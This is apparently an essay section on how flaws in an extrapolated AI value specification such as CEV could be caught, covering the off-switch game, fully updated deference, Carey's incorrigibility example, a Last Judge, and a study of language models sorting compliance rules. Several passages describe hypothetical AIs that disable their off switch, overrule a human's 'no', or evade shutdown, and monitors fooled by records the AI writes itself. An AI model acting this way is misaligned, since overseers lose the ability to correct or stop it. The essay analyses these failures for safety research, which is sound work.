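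Odd behaviour may come from a model's failure to follow the specification rather than from the text itself. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anyone planning to rewrite a clause should first check whether the model can correctly state what the clause requires in the case at hand. If it can and still does something else, new wording is unlikely to help.

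### From the wording to the values

An anomaly proves that the wording is wrong or that the AI misapplied it, but does not by itself prove that the values behind the specification are wrong. The Supreme Court could free the sheriff and still consider the mail just as important. Errors in wording can do as much damage as any others, as the smiley faces show, but they need to be investigated differently.

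A team can start by running the procedure under each reading. If support for letting adults erase painful memories is 80% on one reading of "knew more" and 79% on another, the ambiguity makes no practical difference to that policy. If it is 80% and 35%, the team should ask the authors which reading they meant before they learn which reading gives which verdict, so that they can't choose a reading for its verdict.

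If the authors agree on a reading and the new verdict seems reasonable, the fault was probably in the wording. If the verdict is still monstrous, the wording no longer explains it, and the fault may lie in the data or the idealization.

The authors may also have no answer. Someone who wrote "people" before anyone could copy a mind may never have considered whether a thousand copies of one man count as a thousand people. Once they considered it, the authors might disagree, and they would have to settle that moral question before they could write a better definition.

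## Whether the specification can check itself

CEV offers a way to answer such questions without going back to the people who wrote it. Its definition ends with "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", a phrase Yudkowsky uses for the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself. If nobody decided whether a thousand copies of one man count as a thousand people, the AI could work out what extrapolated people would want the word "people" to mean.

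An *internal check* is a test whose standard comes from the specification or its extrapolation procedure. It can use new facts about the world, but the specification determines what counts as a failure.

### The built-in escape

Someone who gives an AI a fixed list of moral principles needs a separate rule for correcting the list. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that he had not seen any other proposal that allowed for the principles being wrong. He argued that CEV needs no separate rule because its goal of doing what people would want already allows for correction. If extrapolated people would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way.

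The goal also gives the AI a reason to search for its own mistakes, including decisions that people will regret later, and it may be much better at this than any human reviewer. The programmers' first version can therefore be imperfect, as long as that version can work out which procedure people would prefer. If the programmers chose to extrapolate people by fifty years, and extrapolated people would prefer twenty, the next version would use twenty. The mistake would last for one round, whereas a mistake in a fixed list could last forever.

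Yudkowsky also argues that anyone who calls an outcome wrong is comparing it with something better. He asks people who think the rest of humanity is rotten what they are comparing it with. Whatever they say, a human brain produced the answer, and CEV extrapolates human brains. When a reader worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, he similarly replied that an AI can learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it. If he is correct, human reviewers have no standard that the AI lacks. They are also less intelligent than the AI and tempted to impose their own tastes.

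This is a strong argument against reviewers who claim special moral authority. It does less to show that the AI would notice its own errors, because a procedure can read a standard from someone's brain and then lose it during extrapolation. Fred would object to an AI that modelled him as a potted plant, and a complete readout of his brain would contain that objection. But a procedure that modelled him as a plant would still turn the readout into waving leaves. The AI would notice the error only if the objection survived the extrapolation, which may itself be faulty.

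Yudkowsky accepts some of this. He says that nobody can bootstrap from nothing, so the first version must already work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. He also proposes, as a general rule, that people trust nothing until they have seen it work better than they do. Under that rule, the programmers would have to verify that the AI is better than they are at judging whether such an AI works sensibly. To do that, they need some test cases whose answers they know without asking the AI.

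### A vote by the contributors

Arbital describes a design with more than one stage. Its sponsors worry about the possibility Yudkowsky raised, that most extrapolated people would let anyone create conscious beings and hurt them. The sponsors don't want to take over the world to prevent this, and they don't want to look at the outcome and be tempted to adjust it. They could have the AI do the following:

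1. Extrapolate everyone's volition and work out the outcome, without acting on it.
2. Extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors alone, weighted by what each contributed, and let it vote yes or no on that outcome. If the vote is yes, act.
3. If the vote is no, extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes if it had unchecked power. Let the contributors' volition vote on this fallback.
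4. If the vote is no again, shut down safely so that people can think again.

The AI also has to edit the minds it models. If extrapolated people knew about the vote, the majority might moderate its demands just enough to pass, so the AI deletes any concern they have about the vote. It also removes the contributors' tactical thoughts, such as a hope that the fallback would suit them better, because contributors are supposed to say only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow. If the fallback leaves out someone's ruthless parts, that person has little ground for complaint, since those parts would have left out everyone else.

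The vote could detect a mistake in the choice of whose wishes count, but it is much less likely to detect one in the extrapolation procedure, because the AI uses the same procedure on the contributors. Suppose that 40 of 100 faulty specifications fail because most people are callous, and 60 because the procedure weakens everyone's concern for strangers. If the vote catches 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it stops 39 specifications. Of the 61 that pass, 57 have a faulty procedure. These rates are invented, but after any such vote, most of the faults that remained would be ones that affect contributors and everyone else alike.

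A team could improve the design by extrapolating the contributors over a much shorter distance. In the example with eight runs, changing the population moved support for erasing memories by 2 points, while changing the distance moved it by 50. Contributors who had learned the facts and thought for a month might reject an outcome that versions of them extrapolated over fifty years would approve.

### A judge who inherits the mistake

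Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the bargaining fallback, has also criticized the idea of giving an extrapolated person the off switch. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he imagines designers who extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto over the launch of their AI. Their procedure rests on a false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is. It reads the details of Steve's neurons correctly, but because of the assumption, the result is not Steve. Cederborg calls it the Extrapolated Thing.

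The Extrapolated Thing is intelligent enough to understand everything that has happened. It knows that the designers chose the AI's goal and the extrapolation procedure because of a misunderstanding, and the goal makes it uncomfortable. But it also knows that it did not start out as a human, and it is even more uncomfortable vetoing something that humans began, so it approves the launch.

Nobody else would object. Steve does not see the flaw, or he would not have joined the project. The AI sees it but has no reason to regard it as a problem. Cederborg adds that approval despite a known misunderstanding is not suspicious, because any procedure that ordinary humans design will rest on some misunderstandings.

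The Extrapolated Thing's scruples are peculiar, and we can't infer from a single story how often such a judge would fail. But the story does show that making a judge more intelligent is not enough, because a judge can understand a mistake perfectly and still not care about it as Steve would. The judge and the AI share the false assumption, so they can agree and both be wrong.

### Approval as an entry requirement

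Cederborg argues that CEV's requirement that extrapolated people endorse the extrapolation procedure can make matters worse. He imagines a mind called Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement gives minds like Dave a large advantage. Suppose that every reasonable extrapolation of a person called Steve would reject any procedure that favours such minds. The requirement then excludes them all because they object, and Dave may end up representing Steve as a result.

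The requirement can also exclude the minds that understand a flaw. Suppose designers could extrapolate Steve in 100 ways, all of which share a false assumption with the AI's goal. Sixty of the resulting minds recognise the assumption and reject the procedure that produced them. Thirty-five don't recognise it, and five resemble Dave. If the designers insist on self-approval, they exclude the 60 minds that would have used the off switch and must choose the judge from the other 40, all of whom would let the launch go ahead.

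After this selection, the judge approves of the procedure whether or not it is sound, so the approval is not evidence of soundness, although the 60 rejections would have been evidence of a problem. A team that wants a warning should therefore ask every extrapolated mind what it thinks of the procedure and record the answers before excluding anyone. Cederborg doesn't conclude that designers should drop the requirement, and says that reaching that conclusion would take a much longer analysis.

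### Whether an AI can call its own goal wrong

Cederborg says that relying on an AI to notice that its designers chose the wrong extrapolation procedure is like relying on it to notice that it has the wrong goal, because the procedure's details define the goal.

He gives an example in which delegates for everyone on Earth bargain over the future, and one group of fanatics has two conflicting holy laws. Under one law, any world that results from negotiating with heretics is an abomination. The other requires believers to do everything they can to bring up their children in the right religion, which in this case means negotiating. If the procedure extrapolates these fanatics into people who will negotiate, they end up in charge of the universe. If it doesn't, a slightly smaller group with a different religion does. An AI built with either version of the procedure would regard its own result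 as correct, and making the two AIs more intelligent would not make them agree.

Cederborg's argument is a reason not to rely on an AI to find a wrong idealization, but it doesn't apply equally to other errors. An AI whose goal refers to what actual people would want has a reason to find out that it recorded Fred's wishes incorrectly, or that its approximation has drifted away from the procedure it is supposed to follow. It could also discover that extrapolated people reject the procedure, which is the case Yudkowsky's escape covers. But if the idealization makes everyone it extrapolates approve of it, the AI has no other standard to check it against. Someone who thinks the procedure defines the right answer would say there is no error to find in this case.

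Cederborg allows that an extrapolated judge may be worth having, because it might catch a failure of implementation or recognise some bad goals. He compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but is dangerous for one who thinks it protects against everything. He also describes the opposite mistake, in which the judge keeps stopping the launch and a sensible team decides it must be malfunctioning. The team then disables it, fearing that a rival will launch something worse.

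### Checking a source against itself

The philosopher William Alston called an argument *epistemically circular* if it supports the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. If I check my eyesight by looking again at what I thought I saw, the second look also depends on my eyesight. Alston thought such an argument could still justify a belief if the source was in fact reliable. But a person who trusts a crystal ball can make the same argument by consulting the crystal ball, so the argument does not help anyone tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

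Jonathan Vogel's example of *bootstrapping* is a driver who never checks whether her petrol gauge works. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge was right, because it read "full" and the tank is full. After months of this, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable, but a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same record. An AI does something similar if it extrapolates what people would want, acts on the result, and counts each action as a success because it matches the extrapolation.

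Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a related mistake to buying a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first told the truth. The second copy could reveal that the first had a smudged line or a missing page, but it would repeat any false report. Similarly, running an extrapolation twice can reveal a software fault, but both runs will repeat any error in the procedure.

Moral philosophers meet this problem when they define right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, discusses Adam Smith's version, an imaginary spectator who is well informed and impartial. If we ask this spectator whether his reactions set the right standard, he will approve of them, because on reflection he would react in exactly the same way. If we ask a second spectator, we have to explain why the second has the authority to judge the first.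 Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggested asking the spectator instead whether he approves of *our relying* on him. It is logically possible for him to say no, but Ben-Moshe replies that he has no conceivable reason to, so this test is trivial too.

The test is not quite trivial for CEV, because extrapolated people could conceivably reject the procedure. They might value making their own mistakes, or object to an AI that models their minds. A rejection would also be very informative, because it would mean either that people would not want the procedure or that the procedure is faulty because it gets what they would want wrong. A sound specification could produce a rejection only through an error in a particular run.

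Suppose, using invented figures, that a specification has a 10% chance of being faulty, that 25% of faulty specifications reject themselves, and that 1% of sound ones appear to reject themselves because of such a slip. A rejection would then raise the chance of error to about 74%, while approval would lower it only to about 7.8%. Approval is even weaker evidence if the designers discarded every procedure that failed to approve of itself.

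Ben-Moshe's own solution is to have actual people ask whether they can recognise the best version of their ethical selves in the observer. He thinks they can if the idealization is modest, because most people could come close to the observer's point of view by learning the facts and imagining how others feel. Fred could recognise himself in the Fred who knows where the diamond is, but Carlsmith's Joe, who cares about puppies, could not recognise himself in a galaxy-sized brain that cares about patterns of light. The solution therefore fails for long extrapolations, and where it works, it works by giving the final say to people who have not been extrapolated.

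### Treating objections as information

An AI could instead remain uncertain about its goal and learn from people's objections. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple model. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot wants to maximize value for the human but doesn't know *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

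A perfectly rational human who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is at least 0 and stop it otherwise. Waiting is then worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

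Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and her average gain will then be 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

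An AI with an extrapolated value specification could treat complaints as evidence about what people would want, so it would not need a special rule telling it to listen to them. This kind of self-correction is more promising than asking extrapolated people whether they approve, because the objections come from actual people.

The advantage of asking people depends on how well the AI thinks they judge their own interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler may press buttons for no reason, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. An extrapolated value specification treats everyone a little like the toddler, because its premise is that people's present wishes are often mistaken. The further it extrapolates those wishes, the less reason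 the AI has to take today's objections at face value.

Neth points out that the AI may also misread what people tell it. Even a small error rate can matter. If Rob expects to mishear 2% of Alice's answers when the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5, or about 39.7, which is less than the 40 from booking immediately. If he asks anyway and hears "no", he will still expect an average gain of about 2.8 from booking, because the large benefit if he misheard outweighs the small loss if he didn't, so he would overrule her.

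Neth also objects that an AI may not value information at all. The proof that it should value information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though this uncertainty is not enough by itself.

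### When the AI has learned all it can

Yudkowsky's main objection to this approach is *fully updated deference*. An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about its goal does better to learn everything it can about the goal from their behaviour, and then pursue it without deferring. After that, it learns nothing new when people object. If the AI can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even before then, because it expects to do more good later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their model, where the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

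None of this would be a problem if the AI's final conclusion were correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the conditions for deference to work, which include well-founded uncertainty about the goal and a correct model of how humans reveal it. The problem arises when these conditions fail, as in an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI that is supposed to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and it is uncertain only about the colour. Asking humans will help it choose between red and blue, but it can't learn from their answers that they don't want the paperclips.

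An AI that considers the right possibilities can still draw the wrong conclusion from an objection. Suppose an AI is 80% confident that extrapolated people would support letting adults erase painful memories, and actual people then protest. What it learns depends on how likely it thought protests were in each case:

| Chance of protests if extrapolated people would support it | Chance of protests if they would oppose it | AI's confidence in support after the protests |
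|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 57% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% |

In the top row, the protests correct the AI, while in the middle row, the AI ignores them. The AI in the bottom row has accepted Yudkowsky's warning that every good future will horrify people today. It treats the protests as evidence that it is right, and a second, independent wave would raise its confidence to 90%. All three AIs apply Bayes' rule correctly. If the assumed percentages in the bottom row are wrong, protesters cannot correct them by protesting more.

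*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is a single wrong sign. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 to a human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the AI considers both equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the AI's formula is 2 + 52θ, in which case it expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. It will then take that action whatever the human tells it about θ, because both values exceed the safe action's 1.

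The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases in which the AI is faulty and θ is 1. This average loss of 2.5 outweighs the other cases, where she gains at most 2. Telling the faulty AI to shut down does not help, since it treats the instruction as more evidence about θ. The AI is uncertain about θ but certain about the sign, which is wrong. If the programmers hard-code it to obey a shutdown instruction, the human's expected gain is 0.9. However, a faulty AI will avoid the state where this rule applies if it can.

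Carey also shows how a self-check can fail. In a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues, the AI begins by following the human's instructions and tests whether its model can predict them. If the model predicts badly, the AI defers to the human from then on. Carey imagines an AI that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, and the AI's predictions all count as correct, so it stops following instructions and performs the bad one. The test could not reveal the confusion because the AI scored its predictions using the same categories.

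### Knowing when to ask

A more modest AI might handle easy cases itself and refer difficult ones to people, but it would have to identify which cases are difficult. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested a similar ability in language models, which many companies use to check whether an AI agent is obeying rules. Some rules, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", can be checked with a simple calculation, while others, such as a requirement that a disclosure be adequate, need judgment. Rhodes asked four models from three companies to sort 832 conditions into these two types, and collected about 22,000 answers under different instructions and wordings.

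The models agreed almost perfectly about obvious cases, with kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1. On regulations such as the EU's AI Act, kappa was between 0.20 and 0.50. Some models treated too many conditions as simple checks and others too few. When all four models classified a regulatory condition as a simple check, they were right 97% of the time.

The models did worse as a group on 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit. All four tended to treat matters of judgment as simple checks, and their unanimous answers were right only 83% of the time. GPT-4o made this mistake on 1% of the judgment conditions in the regulations but on 71% of those in the agent's rules. These errors are especially hard to notice because no person sees the cases that the system wrongly classifies as simple.

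Rhodes then tried to confirm the models' sorting by writing a program for each condition and comparing its verdicts with those of another language model. As programs agreed more with this judge on one set of cases, their agreement with it on new cases rose from 30% to 77%. But the share of conditions that really were simple checks fluctuated between 56% and 79% as agreement increased. Agreement with the judge showed that a program would reproduce the judge's opinions, including its mistakes. Asking a model the same question five times did not help either, because its answers were often perfectly consistent on matters of judgment.

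In another, more selective method, Rhodes accepted a program only if it used records that the agent could not write, gave a different verdict when someone changed those records, and kept the same verdict when someone only reworded them. This rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called simple, but it also accepted far fewer conditions overall, and 15% of those it accepted were still wrong. The rule about records is also useful well outside credit. If an agent fills in a field that says "customer consent logged", a program that reads the field relies only on what the agent wrote. An AI that monitors people's satisfaction through reports it writes itself has the same problem.

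The evidence is limited because the agent's rules came from one company's system and included only 24 conditions that required judgment, and language models supplied many of the reference answers. The four models are also well behind current ones, although a later reasoning model that Rhodes added made the dangerous kind of mistake even more often, in 92% of those conditions. Sorting rules is much easier than extrapolating values, so the study doesn't show how often an AI would fail to refer a moral question to people. But it gives a reason not to let the AI alone decide which of its verdicts people see.

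### Which errors internal checks can find

The table applies these results to the four kinds of error an extrapolated value specification can have. A check in the middle column may still miss a particular fault.

| Kind of error | What an internal check can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The software executes the procedure incorrectly or approximates it badly | Different verdicts from identical runs, or support that falls when an option gets better | A bias in every available approximation, such as one caused by avoiding conscious simulations |
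| The AI has wrong data about people | Records that contradict one another, or forecasts that later observations contradict | A wrong account of someone's motives that fits everything the AI has observed, or a false record that the AI wrote itself |
| The idealization is wrong | Rejection of the procedure by the people it extrapolates, or a "no" from the contributors' volition | An idealization that changes people until they approve of it, or one that distorts contributors and everyone else in the same way |
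| The AI applies a correct verdict wrongly | Two readings of a term that lead to different actions, if the AI has considered both | A reading that the AI has never considered, or a matter of judgment that it mistakes for a simple check |

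## Checks from outside the specification

An *outside check* on an extrapolated value specification uses a standard and a judge that do not depend on the specification, so it may catch errors that the AI's own calculations would repeat. Similarly, a driver whose petrol gauge is stuck on "full" can find out by dipping a stick into the tank.

### What makes a check independent

If an AI has reorganized a region's hospitals, an inspector checking whether patients are better off needs a standard that doesn't come from the AI, such as what patients said they wanted in studies done before adoption. If she uses the AI's definition of "better off", she can only check whether the AI follows its own definition. The AI should not choose the inspector, and she needs information it does not control. If she relies on medical records that the AI writes, she will confirm whatever it wrote, even if she is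 honest and her standard is excellent.

She also needs some power to act, for detecting errors as well as correcting them, because an AI that can ignore her report can probably also keep other people from reading it.

Independence is a matter of degree. Everyone's standards are shaped by something, and those of an inspector who went to a school run by the AI are shaped partly by the AI. The table compares four checks.

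| Check | Standard | Judge | Information | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vote by the contributors' extrapolated volition | Produced by the extrapolation | Modelled people | Supplied by the AI | Depends on the AI |
| A regret survey run by the AI | People's own | Actual people who live under the specification | Mostly supplied by the AI | None |
| A Last Judge | The judge's own | An actual person, before adoption | The AI's forecast | Can stop the launch |
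| A community outside the specification | The community's own | Actual people who do not live under it | Their own experience, and what they see of their neighbours | Can refuse to join |

A check that is strong in one column can still be limited by weakness in another. Suppose a faulty specification produces an honest forecast half the time, and a judge who sees an honest forecast spots the fault 90% of the time. The judge will catch 45% of the faults. A perfect judge would raise that to only 50%, while making 90% of the forecasts honest would raise it to 81% with the original judge.

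### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would return one bit, 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "stop". He was not sure that a good design would need one. But when a reader worried that CEV might coerce people, he offered the judge as reassurance, replying that CEV could in theory do arbitrarily awful things but the Last Judge would have to say yes first.

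The judge returns only one bit because of what Arbital calls moral hazard, the temptation for programmers who see the outcome to change it to suit themselves. But to repair the procedure, a programmer needs to know exactly what went wrong, and the more of the outcome she sees, the more easily she can impose her own tastes on everyone.

Yudkowsky tests his rules by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they had solved the technical problems and honestly feared ruining the future. He would want them to have many safeguards, but he would not want them to discover that everybody ends up an atheist, because they would be tempted to meddle. They would think he is just as mistaken as he thinks they are, so he thinks he should follow the advice he would give them.

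This is why he allows off switches but not steering wheels. Before the launch, the programmers can dissolve the AI, vote on whether to dissolve it, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. Anyone may decline to take part in a project. He thinks changing a running CEV to make it come out "right" would amount to taking over the world.

Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond that one bit. This would prevent leaks, but a judge who has to die in order to say "stop" has a strong reason to say "proceed". That bias is worse than the programmers' bias, which the design is meant to guard against. Isolating the judge for the rest of the project would leak slightly more information but distort the verdict much less.

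A single bit also gives little information about what went wrong. A judge who saw everyone dead and a judge who saw an unfamiliar form of marriage would both return 0. If the judge could pick one of eight reasons, each rejection would carry another 3 bits. A written explanation could carry far more. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English contains about one bit per letter, so a page of 2,000 letters could carry about 2,000 bits. Most of those bits would not affect the future, but nobody could be sure which ones would.

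Programmers can do some debugging without this conflict. They can study the test cases of Fred and the diamond, the poisoned orange juice and the circular pizza preferences as closely as they like, because they already know acceptable answers and gain no control over the world by checking them. They would leave the forecast of the world to the judge, so catching faults that appear only when the procedure handles billions of people at once would depend on the judge's single yes-or-no answer.

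The judge may also decide wrongly. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that they volunteer as the judge and find that the AI plans to turn infants into something other than human adults. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads a wise-sounding philosophical justification, and has to decide whether this is a reason to stop. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not answer all ten correctly.

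Several judges could jointly return a single bit. The table assumes each judge independently objects to 60% of faulty specifications and 10% of sound ones.

| Rule for stopping | Faulty specifications stopped | Sound specifications stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five objects | 99% | 41% |
| At least two of five object | 91% | 8% |
| At least three of five object | 68% | 1% |

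With these invented rates, requiring objections from two of five judges works better than relying on a single judge in both columns. The advantage shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes, and may disappear if all five look at the same misleading forecast. The judges should at least see different descriptions of the outcome and decide without conferring.

### Why the number of tries matters

If the judge says "stop", the programmers can try something else. Yudkowsky suggests, for example, extrapolating from an idealized generic human or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Even the first failure should make them rethink their whole strategy, because it means they demanded too little of themselves. He sets a limit of about three attempts, or 1.6 bits of influence, but it is not absolute, because he thinks continuing amid accusations of gerrymandering might be better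 than letting humanity perish.

Arbital's warning about hidden flaws is a separate reason for the limit, and it would apply even if the programmers had no wish to steer. Each version of the specification can be sound, have a flaw that the judge sees, or have a flaw that the judge misses. Suppose a good method produces these outcomes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a bad method produces them 2%, 80% and 18% of the time, and the team is equally likely to be using either method.

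| Version that first passes | Chance that it is sound |
|---|---|
| First | 69% |
| Third | 35% |
| Twelfth | 10% |

The judge is as good at the twelfth attempt as at the first, but eleven rejections make it almost certain that the team has the bad method. Nine out of ten versions that pass under that method have hidden flaws.

Real attempts would not be independent, because the team would change each version in response to the last rejection. Those changes could help if the team found the cause of the fault, but they could do harm if the team removed whatever the judge objected to from the forecast without fixing the cause. The one-bit rule gives some protection against this, because programmers who do not know what the judge saw cannot hide it as easily.

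The count of tries has to include versions that the judge never sees. A team that privately discards eleven versions because it dislikes their forecasts, and then submits the twelfth, has used twelve tries and exercised log<sub>2</sub> 12, or about 3.6 bits, of influence. If the team has an AI that can write and screen a thousand versions overnight, its private tries could easily outnumber its official ones.

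### What remains of the judge after launch

Yudkowsky places this check before adoption because, until the AI is irrevocably in motion, anyone can say no and humanity will be no worse off than before. He thinks there must eventually be a last decision, after which the programmers have no special role.

After adoption, a judge who stops the AI no longer leaves everything as it was. If the AI runs the power stations, switching it off may kill people, so the judge might rightly let a moderately bad specification continue. The judge will also have lived under the specification, perhaps for decades. But the judge can have better information than before adoption, because people can look at what has happened instead of a forecast.

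Before launch, the team could copy the forecast shown to the Last Judge and store it where the AI cannot alter it, then later compare it with what happens. If the judge approved a future in which 90% of towns elect their own councils, and only 40% do so ten years later, the AI made a bad forecast, misled the judge, or met circumstances that nobody foresaw. This comparison can show, without any moral theory, that the actual future differs from the one the judge approved, but it cannot reveal a fault in the approved future itself.

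An off switch that stays available poses a problem for Yudkowsky's rule. Someone who can say "proceed" or "stop" every month for ten years makes 120 decisions, which could carry up to 120 bits. She can steer the AI by threatening to stop it whenever it does something she dislikes. If she can stop it only once and for good, she chooses among 121 possibilities (one of the 120 months, or never), which is about 6.9 bits. That is still over four times what Yudkowsky would allow the programmers. A continuing check therefore weakens the protection against moral hazard, though a check that many people share seems less dangerous than one held by the people who built the AI. An inspector who can publish her findings but cannot stop anything has even less leverage.

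### Changing one thing at a time

In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can learn from social reforms only by making them piecemeal. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*, he describes a reformer who changes one institution, such as health insurance or the schools, compares the results with what she expected, and watches for unwanted effects. Someone who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, he argues, changes so much at once that nobody can tell which measure caused which result.

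If an AI introduces ten rules in one year, and the share of people who regret its decisions rises from 5% to 15%, the cause could be any of the ten rules or any combination of them, which makes 1,023 possibilities. If the AI introduces one rule a year and the share jumps after the sixth, people can check that rule first.

Popper also thought that wholesale planners are tempted to remake people to fit the new society. This destroys the test of whether the society works, because planners can answer that anyone who dislikes living there is not yet fit for it. An extrapolated value specification makes this reply easy to give, since a person who objects may simply not have grown into the person who would approve. Popper's argument does not prove that the reply is false, but it shows that if people accept it in every case, no amount of unhappiness can count against the specification.

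Errors would be easier to trace if CEV chose a small set of background rules and left the details of people's lives alone, as Yudkowsky imagines it might. Ordinary people could learn all the rules in a reasonable time. A judge who knows that there are twenty rules can ask which of them caused the town's hospital to close, but if an AI arranges every detail separately, there may be no specific rule to blame. Yudkowsky would not build this idea into the first version, because it is a guess and would add complexity.

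Piecemeal change has limits. Two reforms can be harmless separately and dangerous together, as when one closes a small hospital and the other closes the road to the next nearest hospital. Introducing them one at a time would still help, because the harm would appear with the second reform, which would suggest that the combination caused it. Errors that stay small until the AI becomes powerful are harder to deal with. In the railway model by Cross and colleagues, a gradual start would have looked reassuring.

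Delay also has a downside. If a new medical system would save 100,000 lives a year, trying it on a tenth of the population for three years would leave 270,000 people to die whom the system could have saved. So there is a case for moving quickly when the benefit is easy to measure and the change is easy to undo, and for moving slowly when a reform changes what people value.

### Experiments in living

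People can test a reform against what they expected, but they may have been mistaken about what makes a life good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill recommended "experiments of living" so that people could find out in practice what various ways of life are worth. Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) uses Mill's own life to explain how a life can be evidence about values.

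Mill's father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. Mill devoted himself to reforming society on that basis. At twenty he asked whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realized that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Reading, especially Wordsworth's poetry, helped him recover. Anderson treats the episode as a test that Bentham's theory failed. Mill had lived by it about as fully as anyone could, and it neither explained his misery nor offered a way out. His later view, which distinguished higher from lower pleasures and gave more importance to cultivating the feelings, explained both the crisis and the recovery.

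On this reading, a theory of the good makes claims about what will happen to people who live by it, so the evidence goes beyond their reports of satisfaction or regret. The theory loses credibility if they run into crises it cannot account for. Suppose an extrapolation implies that people would be better off without private property, and a community of volunteers gives it up. If they quarrel over tools for a year and then settle down, as the AI forecast, the conclusion remains credible. It becomes less credible if they grow listless and the AI has to invent an explanation afterwards.

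One life proves little about a theory of value, since Mill might have broken down from overwork or his father's severity whatever theory he held. People would need many experiments, with different kinds of people, to tell a bad conception of the good from bad luck.

### Communities outside the specification

If a specification governs everyone, there is nobody outside it to compare with. Introducing a rule in some regions first allows a comparison, but only until the rule applies everywhere. Some communities could instead stay outside the specification permanently, with their own laws, schools and news. People could then see how life goes without it, and there would still be people who could judge the specification by values it has not shaped.

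The people who chose to live in such communities would probably be unusual, so any difference in their happiness might have nothing to do with the specification. If 200 towns volunteered to stay outside it and the organizers chose 100 of them by lottery, the two groups would start out similar and could be compared fairly. The result would apply only to the kind of town that volunteers.

Keeping the communities separate is harder. If the AI discovers a cure for cancer and shares it, the outsiders' lives improve because of the specification, but if it withholds the cure, people die for the sake of a comparison. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment works, and they may end a trial early so that everyone can have it. The communities are mainly useful for keeping an independent view of what is worth wanting, so they could accept medicines and still refuse the AI's schools,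 news and moral advice.

People who have lived both in a place under the specification and in one without it would be especially valuable witnesses. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. But moving may change a person as much as becoming a vampire does in L. A. Paul's thought experiment, and people who move one way may differ from those who move the other. Their testimony would be more convincing if people moving in both directions reported the same fault, such as that those who live under the specification no longer make serious decisions for themselves.

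Communities that live outside the specification may abuse people within them. Slaveholders in 1800, for example, would have been eager to live outside a specification that abolished slavery. Victims are less likely to be trapped in a community that anyone can leave, although this does little for young children. Someone other than the AI would have to decide which communities are acceptable, because the AI could close those whose members criticize the specification.

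### A say over preferences about oneself

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg looks at these safeguards from the point of view of Bill, one of billions of people with no special connection to the judge. An AI that serves humanity's preferences will adopt some preferences about Bill, including other people's wishes about how he should live or what should happen to him. Cederborg argues that if Bill has no meaningful influence over which of these the AI adopts, he has no reason to think it will want to help him rather than hurt him.

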